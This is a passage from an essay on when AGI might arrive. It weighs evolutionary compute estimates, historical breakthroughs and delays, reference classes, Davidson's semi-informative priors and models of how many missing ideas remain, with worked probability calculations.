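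The brain therefore supports premise 3, that new techniques can remove the remaining limits. If a computer can imitate the brain's physical processes closely enough, no limit common to all computers prevents AGI. Some people doubt that a computer can do this, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Few specialists agree with him. However, the brain doesn't show that deep learning is the right method, because it may learn in a way that gradient descent cannot match.

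An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not when people will achieve it. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. But people had watched birds for thousands of years without learning to fly. Powered flight came within reach only shortly before 1903, when builders had light petrol engines, better measurements of how wings perform, and a way to steer. A design can also be short but hard to find, just as no computer could find a random 20-character password by trying every combination.

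The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution can produce human intelligence, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) lists the steps this inference requires. Evolution's success has to show that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, this has to show that it is not extremely difficult for engineers, and engineers then have to produce it before too long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the step from evolution to engineers relies on optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence, and that someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need to mention evolution at all. In the argument from the size of the field, premise 2 has to justify that optimism.

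### How hard it was for evolution

Human existence does not by itself show that evolution found intelligence easily, because of an observation selection effect. Everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person can infer from their own existence. According to one principle, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since far more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that some may object to this reasoning because it settles how easily intelligence evolves almost without looking at the evolutionary record.

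Other animals provide evidence that avoids the selection effect. Sarma and colleagues mention octopuses, elephants and corvids (the crow family), all of which evolved traits related to intelligence. People could have existed even if octopuses had been stupid, so the selection effect does not explain why octopuses are clever. The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, which suggests that evolution can reach a fair level of intelligence by more than one route. But only one surviving species has developed science, so the last step to human intelligence could still have been very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, theories on which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

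The selection effect weakens the inference that AGI is easy, but not the case that AGI is possible, because the brain exists no matter how lucky its origin was.

### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Another version of the argument is meant to work without insight into intelligence. With enough computation, developers could simulate a vast population of artificial creatures, keep the most intelligent, vary them and repeat. If this worked, it would set an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, because developers could substitute computation for the missing ideas.

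Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much they would need. They put the number of neurons in all the world's insects at about 10²⁴, and raise this tenfold, to 10²⁵, to include other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run these neurons a billion times faster than life. The most detailed models they consider need about 10¹⁰ operations for each second of a neuron's activity, so the total is

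10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second

for a whole year. The lower end of their range is 10³¹. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the forecast on several "biological anchors", which, Epoch AI explains, use the computation that "trained" the human brain as a guide to how much AI will need. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that all nervous systems together performed 10²⁵ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), for a total of 10⁴¹ operations. The uncertainty is enormous, and Epoch AI gives 10⁵² as the upper end for this anchor.

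*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, says that GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020 and that the available computation has since grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If this growth continues for ten more years, and spending then levels off while chips get cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year, developers would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 2088.

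Even that date is probably too early. An H100 performs roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ operations would take more than a hundred million times the energy the world uses in a year. Chips will become more efficient, but nobody can assume they will improve enough.

A better-designed search could need much less computation. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and much of the selection was for other things, such as defenses against parasites and ways for parasites to evade them. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom write that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that they have no good basis for an estimate. On the growth assumptions above, saving five orders of magnitude would move the date from 2088 to about 2059, and saving ten to about 2034. Saving 25 would leave 10¹⁶ operations, which a laptop can do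 in a few hours. Nobody has evolved a general intelligence on a laptop, so savings on that scale are either impossible or require ideas that nobody has had yet.

Benson-Tilsen makes this objection more generally in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He broadly accepts that a big enough evolutionary search would eventually find AGI, but he expects early attempts to produce "basically nothing", because the creatures would not get far beyond the abilities their designers gave them. Designers could simulate physics in more detail or search for better artificial worlds, but both take more computation. Shortcuts that save computation might also remove something evolution needed. Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful. They think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning could work better than a copy of nature.

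Benson-Tilsen also thinks that evolution needs a lot of serial time, because each generation has to live before selection can produce the next. For example, 300 million generations would take nearly ten years at one second each, and about 570 years at one minute each. Extra chips allow a larger population, but they don't let a generation start before the previous one has finished.

Critics also disagree about whether 10⁴¹ is too high or too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists Jennifer Lin's objection that the figure leaves out the search for an architecture; including it would raise the estimate. Marius Hobbhahn argues that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, which would lower the estimate, and he would give the anchor a weight of only 3 percent. The selection effect also suggests that the figure is too low. If only one Earth-like planet in a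 thousand produces intelligence, a developer should expect to rerun evolution about a thousand times before it works.

The evolutionary search is therefore a poor fallback if researchers run out of ideas. In its raw form it is out of reach for decades at least, and the versions that need less computation depend on the kind of new technique that the search was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Breakthroughs that experts did not expect

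Optimists often point to experts who dismissed something shortly before it happened. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms. Leo Szilard later recalled that a newspaper report of the speech annoyed him and set him thinking. He soon conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that trigger more reactions, though he didn't yet know which element could sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported evidence that uranium splits around the start of 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

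Rutherford was largely right about the methods he knew, because firing particles at atoms took far more energy than it released. But he mistook a limit of those methods for a limit of nuclear physics. Concluding from frozen weights that AI can never learn on the job would be the same kind of mistake.

The Wright brothers could not tell how close they were to flight, though they knew the problem better than almost anyone. Wilbur recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two made their first flight in December 1903. Shortly before that flight, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine would need some new metal or new force.

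These stories show that success can be near even when experts are pessimistic, but not how often it is. Physicists have also dismissed many designs for perpetual motion machines, but few people retell those stories, because the machines didn't work.

### Goals that took longer than hoped

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, draws the opposite lesson from history. In a 2018 essay that AI Impacts quotes, he lists problems that took a very long time and predicts that human-level AI will take "hundreds of years".

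His first case is gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916. Fifty-one years later, when lasers and computers were already in commercial use, Rainer Weiss sketched a way to detect them that eventually worked. It took another 48 years to build a sensitive enough instrument, which detected the first wave in 2015. If a missing technique for AI needed comparable engineering, it could miss a deadline in the 2060s even if someone published the right idea tomorrow.

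Brooks writes that for well over sixty years, controlled fusion had been predicted to be forty years away. In December 2022 an American laboratory released more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction released. The Sun is an existence proof for fusion, but that has not helped anyone predict when a fusion power plant will work.

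P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It has stayed open for more than half a century, although whoever answered it would become famous. Engineering delays cannot explain this, because answering it takes, as Brooks puts it, "just thinking". AI systems produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis in 2026, but even a confirmed refutation would not answer P versus NP.

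Brooks chose these cases because they took a long time, just as optimists choose Szilard and the Wrights because they were quick. His cases also differ from AI in effort. For decades after 1916 hardly anyone tried to detect gravitational waves, whereas companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. The first 51 years are therefore a poor guide to AI, though the 48 years of engineering that followed are harder to dismiss.

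The history of AI gives Brooks more support. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, expected a group of ten to make "a significant advance" on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. None beat the champion in a match until 1997. Simon also predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Chalmers, whom AI Impacts also quotes, wrote in 2010 that many such forecasts had not been obviously unreasonable at the time. He found their failure more instructive for that reason, since a forecast that seems reasonable today could fail in the same way.

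More recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it assumed that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she had expected to be about 30 percent a year but which was about 200 percent. She had warned that she had spent the least time on that part. The review calls her original date no longer plausible, but AGI has not arrived, so only her inputs have proved too cautious so far.

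Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns of the dangers of AI, had criticised Cotra's method with an argument similar to the one from the size of the field. He expected that if deep learning was not going to reach AGI until the 2050s, people would find a new paradigm before then. The review says he was right that progress would be faster, but notes that no new paradigm had appeared by 2026. The faster progress came from scaling and improving the existing one, so his prediction about new paradigms remains untested.

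### Fuller lists of past problems

A researcher can avoid cherry-picking examples by first collecting a list of problems and then checking how long each one took to resolve. Bergal did this in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, using a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia that AI Impacts had compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020.

Nobody knows how long the unsolved conjectures will stay open, so it is hard to calculate an average wait. Leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, which counts each open conjecture up to its present age and then removes it from the calculation. Suppose someone proves one of ten conjectures after 20 years, so 90 percent are still open. Two others are unsolved and only 30 years old, so they are removed at that point, leaving seven. If someone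 then proves one of those seven after 50 years, the estimated share still open is 0.9 × 6/7, or about 77 percent.

Half of the conjectures were still open after about 117 years, and the data fitted a constant chance of about 0.6 percent per year of being solved. At that constant rate, a conjecture that has been open for a century is no more likely to be solved in the next year than a new one. If the search for a missing idea follows the same pattern, decades of failed attempts would not have brought researchers closer to it.

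The pattern may not last, because AI systems now prove theorems too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models, with varying degrees of autonomy, solved more than half the problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers once predicted that computers would completely revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he says that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Past waiting times for conjectures could therefore greatly overestimate the waits in the next few decades, though they would be a better guide to missing techniques that AI systems cannot easily test.

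*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, lists 11 major achievements that took a median of 75 years, in fields such as physics, medicine, transport and energy. Davidson considers ambitious goals that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to reach the most relevant comparison for AGI. Of his comparisons, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they resemble AGI least.

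### Survivorship bias

All 11 achievements on Davidson's list succeeded, so the list is vulnerable to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its successes. Suppose scientists pursue 100 ambitious goals. Twenty are fairly easy, with a 50% chance of success within 50 years, and eighty are hard, with a 50% chance within 1,000 years. After a century, they will have reached about 15 of the easy goals and 5 of the hard ones. A historian who studies only those 20 successes will find a median wait of about 38 years, while the median for all 100 goals is about 680 years.

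Davidson recognises this bias and tries to correct for it. He estimates that such a goal has a 50 percent chance of success within 50 years of effort on optimistic assumptions, and a 25 percent chance within 100 years on conservative ones. How much to correct is a matter of judgment, because nobody has a complete list of failed or abandoned goals.

The bias can also make problems look harder than they are. Bergal notes that especially difficult conjectures may become more famous, while a conjecture that somebody proves within a year may never get a name. She adds that an old conjecture is perhaps more likely to be remembered if somebody solved it, which would make the typical wait look shorter. These errors may partly cancel out, but we can't tell from the list by how much.

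Davidson also uses a check that does not depend on remembering past successes. A forecasting method that gives AGI a high chance because a serious field is pursuing it should also apply to other transformative technologies that scientists are pursuing now. Suppose there are ten of these and each has a 5 percent chance of success per year. We would then expect about four to arrive within a decade, but Davidson expects fewer than one over two decades.

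### Choosing the reference class

The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from is called a reference class. To see how much the choice matters, take one missing idea and assume that it has a constant chance of being found each year. If the typical wait, meaning the time until the chance reaches 50 percent, is m years, the chance of finding it within T years is

P(T) = 1 − 2^(−T/m)

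The table applies this formula to the next 25 years.

| Reference class | Typical wait | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that defeated earlier AI systems, such as ARC-AGI-1 and SCAN's longer commands | about 5 years | 97% |
| Davidson's 11 achievements, uncorrected | 75 years | 21% |
| Remembered mathematical conjectures | 117 years | 14% |
| Ambitious scientific goals, Davidson's conservative estimate | about 240 years | 7% |

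The same idea goes from nearly certain to unlikely, although the idea itself hasn't changed. The first row is the most vulnerable to survivorship bias because it consists of tests that critics designed around the weaknesses of systems at the time and that systems later passed. Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon, of which people have achieved only the last.

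Davidson's own forecast shows the same sensitivity. His probability of AGI by 2036 ranges from about 0.5 to 12 percent across the starting assumptions he considers defensible. He wrote before the advances of the 2020s and deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were, so these figures are not a current forecast.

The missing ideas may also belong in different classes. Continual learning has many researchers and partial solutions, so it resembles the AI tests in the first row more than a mathematical conjecture does. A new way of forming concepts is closer to the ambitious goals in the last row. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs both should judge each by the record of its own class.

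## Putting a probability on discoveries nobody has made

Choosing a reference class for a missing idea makes sense only if people can say something useful about when an unknown idea will arrive. Premise 4, that a few decades is long enough, depends on the same assumption. Some philosophers and AI researchers have given reasons to doubt that assumption.

### Can anyone predict an unknown idea?

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge. Anyone who had predicted the transformer in 1990 in enough detail to build one would have invented it then. New knowledge strongly affects history, so Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

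This argument applies to predicting the content of a discovery. People can still estimate when a given problem will be solved by some means or other, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A closer parallel is the roadmap that the chip industry published from the 1990s, which set targets many years ahead and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. Engineers met many of them anyway. The industry could set such targets because chips had already improved through a long series of similar steps. AGI has no such record because nobody has built it, though AI research does have a record of smaller steps.

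In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford showed that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their time and that later scientists accepted. He calls these theories "unconceived alternatives" and draws his main examples from nineteenth-century work on heredity. He argues that today's scientists are probably overlooking some too. If the same is true of AI, better methods probably exist that nobody has thought of, and a critic who rejects every known remedy for a limit hasn't shown that no remedy exists. But Stanford's history doesn't indicate when anyone would find such methods, and it includes only alternatives that somebody eventually thought of.

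Genewein and colleagues compare four routes by which AI might progress beyond AGI. They write that scaling is the only one for which forecasters can fit a model to past data, and they call true paradigm shifts near impossible to predict. Yet they think such shifts are likely to come when researchers can get no further by evolving the current recipe, which is a prediction about timing but not about what the new paradigm will be.

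### Two mistakes about missing ideas

Before any discovery, nobody knows how to make it, whether it is two years away or two hundred. So the fact that nobody knows how to build AGI doesn't show that it is far away, though people often reason that way. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction only nine years before Fermi had a working reactor. Not knowing how is good evidence only against the nearest dates, because people still need time to develop an idea after they have it. Even the transformer took three years to lead to GPT-3.

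Some people make the opposite mistake of counting a missing idea as already found because they expect somebody to find it. Their expectation is only a reason to think people will have the idea later. Benson-Tilsen calls this an "accounting mistake" in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*.

This mistake inflates the forecast from the two-question formula. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that AGI needs no new technique, and a 50 percent chance that researchers find the missing techniques in time if it does need them. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If the same person then raises the first estimate to 60 percent because researchers are good at finding techniques, the total becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent. The extra 20 points come from counting the researchers' skill twice, since the 50 percent estimate already includes it.

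A milder version of the mistake is to assume that AGI will arrive unless someone can name an obstacle. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that this assumption often works for things that grow. For example, farmers bred better animals for centuries without understanding heredity. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders started with animals that evolution had already made to work, and that engineers can trust a new design if it resembles many earlier ones, but nobody has built anything like AGI. He compared AGI to a bridge, which doesn't hold weight merely because nobody can see a reason it wouldn't.

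### A forecast based on past failures

A forecaster who wants to avoid both mistakes can start with how long people have tried and failed. The simplest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. To apply it to AGI, the forecaster treats each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumes that, before the first trial, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

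Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains this as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. They keep the forecaster from concluding that something will never happen because it hasn't happened yet. After 70 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent.

Before the first trial, when n is 0, the formula gives a chance of one half, which is too high. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. If each trial were a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would be 99 percent. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will probably stand for about another month. Anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to last much longer.

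Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the number of imaginary trials. Suppose there are v successes and u failures, which he calls virtual successes and virtual failures. They correspond to an initial belief about p in which each value has a weight proportional to

p^(v−1) · (1 − p)^(u−1)

The average of p under this belief is v/(v + u). This is the first-trial probability, f, meaning the chance of success in the very first trial. Every real failure multiplies the weight of each value of p by (1 − p), which has the same effect as adding one to u. After n failures the average is therefore v/(v + u + n). Since f = v/(v + u), the sum v + u equals v/f, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

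v/(n + v/f)

The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster gives up the initial belief. With f at 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. If v is 1, most terms cancel when one multiplies the yearly chances of failure together, and the chance of success within y more years is

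y/(n + y + 1/f − 1)

For the 30 years from 2026, y is 30 and n is 70.

| First-trial probability f | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 30% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 15% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 7.5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 2.7% |

Davidson favours an f between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He bases this range on the reference classes that the previous section described, and also on how rarely any technology has transformed work and society. (Epoch AI's explainer gives his best guess for f as 4 percent, but that figure is his chance of AGI by 2036. An f of 4 percent would raise the 30-year chance from 7.5 to 24 percent.)

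With f at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. The low estimate comes almost entirely from the initial belief that AGI is hard, rather than from the failures since 1956. People who cite those failures as proof that AGI is far off therefore give them too much weight.

After 70 failed yearly trials since 1956, and with one virtual success, the chance of success within 30 years cannot exceed 30/(70 + 30), or 30 percent, even if f is almost 1. A higher estimate requires starting the count later. If the relevant effort began in 2012, when deep learning took off, only 14 trials have failed, and Laplace's value of f gives 67 percent. With f at 1/300, the later start raises the chance only from 7.5 to 8.7 percent.

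### Counting research instead of years

A year in which 20,000 people work on AI should count for more than a year in which 20 do, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

He uses percentages because of a model like the idea production function, with λ at 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If S is the total number of researcher-years so far, adding up progress over time gives

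A^β = β · θ · S

so A, the level of technology, is proportional to S^(1/β). Each 1 percent increase in S then raises A by the same percentage, which is about 2 percent if β is 0.5. Davidson adds the assumption that each 1 percent improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This makes sense for someone who has no idea whether AGI needs ten times today's technology or a million times. It makes less sense if A measures only efficiency and AGI requires a new kind of method.

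To choose f for these trials, Davidson assumes that yearly trials would give the right answer for a field growing at an ordinary rate, which he takes to be 4.3 percent a year, the growth rate of American research as a whole between 1930 and 2014. He estimates that AI research grew by about 11 percent a year, so each year of it counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. This adds past failures, which lower the estimate, and future attempts, which raise it. The attempts matter more, so his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent. Over the 30 years from 2026, the chance would be about 14 percent instead of 7.5 if the field kept growing at 11 percent a year.

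Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the computation behind the largest AI system so far, which gives a central estimate of 15 percent by 2036. He then combines all three kinds of trial with a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and gives less weight to the versions that made the lack of AGI by 2020 more surprising. The result is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

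These figures are for a forecast made in 2020. Davidson calculated that the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent if it had not arrived by 2025, which is the better figure to quote now.

Computation has also grown faster than he allowed for. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3. If training computation has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2020, as a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast estimates, developers have already reached that level. In his model, most of the attempts he expected by 2036 would then have already taken place and failed. A strict user of the model would therefore lower the forecast, but most people became more optimistic over the same six years because the systems improved so much.

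### What Davidson's model leaves out

This conflict arises because the model contains no information about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone isolated since 1956 who received one report a year, giving the number of researchers, the amount of computation and the news that AGI had not arrived. This person would know nothing about chatbots, ARC-AGI-3 or computer-checked proofs. Davidson wants a forecaster to start from his figure and adjust it for such evidence.

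The adjustment can go in either direction. Davidson thinks his figures are too high for the next year or two, because the systems of his time were plainly far from AGI. The evidence of 2026 probably justifies a higher figure than his for the next thirty years. AI systems now do much of what people once thought only AGI could do, and a researcher who knows this has better information than the person in isolation. Researchers have to judge how much higher the figure should be, because the model doesn't provide a way to calculate it.

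Another weakness is that the forecast hardly depends on the definition of AGI. Davidson defines it as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. This is stricter than matching an average person, but he admits that his comparisons are too vague to give a different f for a slightly easier or harder goal.

The model also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. If AGI needs several discoveries in a particular order, success in 1957 was practically impossible, and the chance should have risen as researchers made the earlier discoveries. Davidson tested this by simulating a process with several steps. When he gave this process and the original model the same chance of success within the first 100 years, their yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two after about 50 years. The results are similar because the forecaster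 doesn't know how many steps remain in the simulation, and there may be only one.

The forecast probability is much lower if the forecaster knows that several discoveries are missing. Davidson calculates it by assuming that each discovery is independent, has a generous f of 1/2, and has been sought without success since 1956. The chance of making a single missing discovery by 2036 is then 20 percent, and the chance of making all of three missing discoveries is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. By 2120, the chances rise to 61 percent for one discovery and 22 percent for all three.

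This version assumes that finding one idea is no evidence of how hard the others are to find. If AGI had needed a thousand ideas and researchers had already found 997, the forecast for the last three would be the same as if they had found none. But a long run of successes would be good evidence that researchers could find the remaining ideas too.

### Several missing ideas

Another approach is to estimate how often the field finds ideas of the right kind. Suppose AGI needs k more ideas, and the field finds one every five years on average. The ideas arrive at random, so one may follow another within months or after decades, but the average rate never changes. Over T years the expected number of ideas is m = T/5, and the chance that at least k arrive is

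P = 1 − e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k ideas arrive. Over 30 years, m is 6. If three ideas are missing, the sum in brackets is 1 + 6 + 18 = 25, and e^(−6) is about 0.0025. The chance of falling short is therefore about 6 percent, and the chance of finding all three is about 94 percent. The table also gives the chances if the field finds ideas half or twice as fast.

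| Missing ideas | One every 10 years | One every 5 years | One every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 58% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 18% | 71% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8% | 76% |

One idea every 2.5 years is close to the recent pace of deep learning, from attention in 2014 to reasoning models in 2024. Whether that pace is the right comparison depends on how hard the missing ideas are to find. Ten ideas like chain-of-thought prompting would probably arrive in time, but a single idea as hard to find as a way to train deep networks, which researchers lacked for decades, could take longer than 30 years.

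The table assumes that the field as a whole finds one idea every five years, however many are missing. If researchers could look for all ten at once, with an average wait of five years for each, the chance of finding all ten within 30 years would be 98 percent instead of 8. The truth is probably somewhere between ten steps that must follow one another and ten separate projects. Researchers could work on a better way to learn from few examples and a better memory at the same time, but they may need a new kind of training before they can see what else is missing.

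The calculation also covers only the time until somebody has the last idea. If developers then need five years to make it work at scale, only 25 of the 30 years are left for discovery, and the chance of finding all five missing ideas in time falls from 71 to 56 percent.

### Counting small ideas and large ones

The number of missing ideas, k, depends on how finely a forecaster divides them. One forecaster might count continual learning as one idea, and another might split it into a way to store new knowledge and a way to protect old knowledge. Splitting every idea in two doubles k, but it also doubles the rate at which the field finds ideas. The chance of finding all the missing ideas in time is 71 percent for five ideas found at a rate of one every five years, and 76 percent for ten ideas at one every two and a half years. The choice therefore makes little difference if the forecaster divides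 ideas the same way when estimating k and the rate.

Changing what counts as a discovery partway through the estimate makes a large difference. Someone who lists ten small gaps, but then estimates the rate of discovery from rare breakthroughs like the transformer, gets a probability of 8 percent instead of 76 percent.

The Median Group, a small research organization, tried to make such counts more rigorous. In 2018 it published a timeline of the insights behind the AI of that time, going back to China's Han dynasty. It also built an interactive forecasting model in which AI progresses as insights accumulate, meaning advances in understanding that let a system do more with the same resources.

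To see how a count of insights leads to a date, suppose a list contains 200 and researchers have lately added two a year. If those 200 are 80 percent of what AGI needs, 50 are missing, and finding them will take about 25 years. If they are half, 200 are missing, and it will take a century. Researchers can estimate the rate from the historical record, but not the fraction already found, and the result depends mostly on that fraction. As Epoch AI points out, this makes the Median Group's approach closely related to forecasts based on how much of the work is done. Davidson designed his model so that it wouldn't require an estimate of how much is done.

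Any such list also leaves out recent insights that have yet to produce results, which would make discovery look slower than it is.

### When nobody knows the number

If ideas arrive at random, the time until the k-th one follows an Erlang distribution, which the table above uses. To account for uncertainty about how many ideas are missing, Benson-Tilsen suggests starting with a mixture of these distributions for different values of k, then adjusting it for the number of original researchers. He has not built the model, but a simple version shows how it would work.

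Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that one idea is missing, 30 percent that three are, 30 percent that five are, and 20 percent that ten are. At one idea every five years, the chance of finding them all within 30 years is

0.2 × 99.8 + 0.3 × 94 + 0.3 × 71 + 0.2 × 8 ≈ 71 percent

Most of the remaining 29 percent comes from the cases with five or ten missing ideas. The mixture gives 42 percent at half the rate and 95 percent at twice the rate. Averaging over k means the forecaster doesn't have to choose a single number of missing ideas, but they still need to know the rate.

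The rate is also the main difference between this example and Benson-Tilsen's own dates for AGI. He defines AGI as something that could change the world as much as humanity has, and by the same means, working out how to work things out. He puts the chance at 3 to 10 percent in roughly the next 10 to 15 years and 40 to 45 percent in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. Two missing ideas that take an average of 35 years each would produce almost the same figures. He gives his own estimates reluctantly, and writes that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

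The models also differ in how the hazard rate changes over time. This is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. In Davidson's model with yearly trials, the hazard rate falls slowly, because each failure is a sign that AGI is harder than people hoped. With five ideas missing and one arriving every five years on average, it rises from about 0.3 percent in the fifth year to 9 percent in the thirtieth, because by then researchers probably have most of them. In a mixture, the hazard rate can rise at first and then fall once so much time has passed that the number of missing ideas was probably large.

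Under Davidson's model, the chance of AGI arriving in 2041 falls slightly if it has not arrived by 2040. In a model where AGI requires several undiscovered ideas, the chance could rise after ten more years without AGI, if researchers had found some of those ideas in that time.

### If research stops growing so fast

All these constant-rate calculations leave out changes in the amount of research. Shulman's argument that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high holds only while inputs grow unusually fast. The number of AI researchers can't grow by 11 percent a year forever, since at that rate the field would be 23 times its present size after 30 years and over 500 times after 60.

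In Davidson's model with researcher-year trials, the hazard rate falls when a field's growth slows, much as progress does in the idea production function. If a field has grown by 11 percent a year for a long time, all its past work equals only about ten years of work at its current size. If it then stops growing, each further year adds a smaller percentage to the total and so contains fewer trials.

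The next table applies this to Davidson's central value of f, starting from a hazard rate of about 0.5 percent a year in 2026.

| Growth in researchers after 2026 | Chance of AGI within 30 years | Hazard rate after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 11% a year | 14% | 0.45% a year |
| 4.3% a year | 9% | 0.23% a year |
| None | 7% | 0.12% a year |

If growth stops, the hazard rate falls by about three quarters, but the chance of a discovery over the whole 30 years only halves. Even without growth, the field would do about three times as much research in that time as everyone had done before 2026. This is the strongest reason to consider the size of the field as well as its growth. It applies mainly to the next few decades, because each year of research by a field of constant size adds a smaller share to the total already done.

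The fall is sharper when the estimate is based on computation. In one of his alternatives, Davidson assumes that training AGI takes at least 10²¹ operations, about what a human brain performs in two weeks, and that there is an 80 percent chance it takes no more than the 10⁴¹ operations of the evolution anchor. He spreads that 80 percent evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between them, or 4 percent for each.

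The largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so developers have covered the first five orders of magnitude without reaching AGI, and each remaining one now has a chance of about 5 percent. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers cover more than half an order of magnitude annually, which gives a hazard rate of about 2.8 percent. If spending levelled off and only chips improved, at 1.5-fold a year, the hazard rate would drop to 0.9 percent. Over 30 years, the chance of AGI would be about 27 percent if spending levelled off now and 46 percent if it levelled off in ten years. This version assumes that AGI needs only enough computation, so it is a poor guide to missing ideas that computation can't replace.

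In practice the fall would probably be gradual. Researchers need years to make full use of chips companies have already bought, and a discovery from the last year of rapid growth would keep leading to others for some time.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers may pursue paradigm shifts more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling. Suppose the share of the field working on alternatives to the current recipe rose from a tenth to three tenths. Effort on alternatives would triple even if the field didn't grow, so the total number of researchers could be a misleading guide to the hazard rate for the ideas that matter most. But a ceiling could also frighten investors. If funding fell by two thirds and the number of researchers fell with it, effort on alternatives would be no higher than before.

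### Putting numbers into the formula

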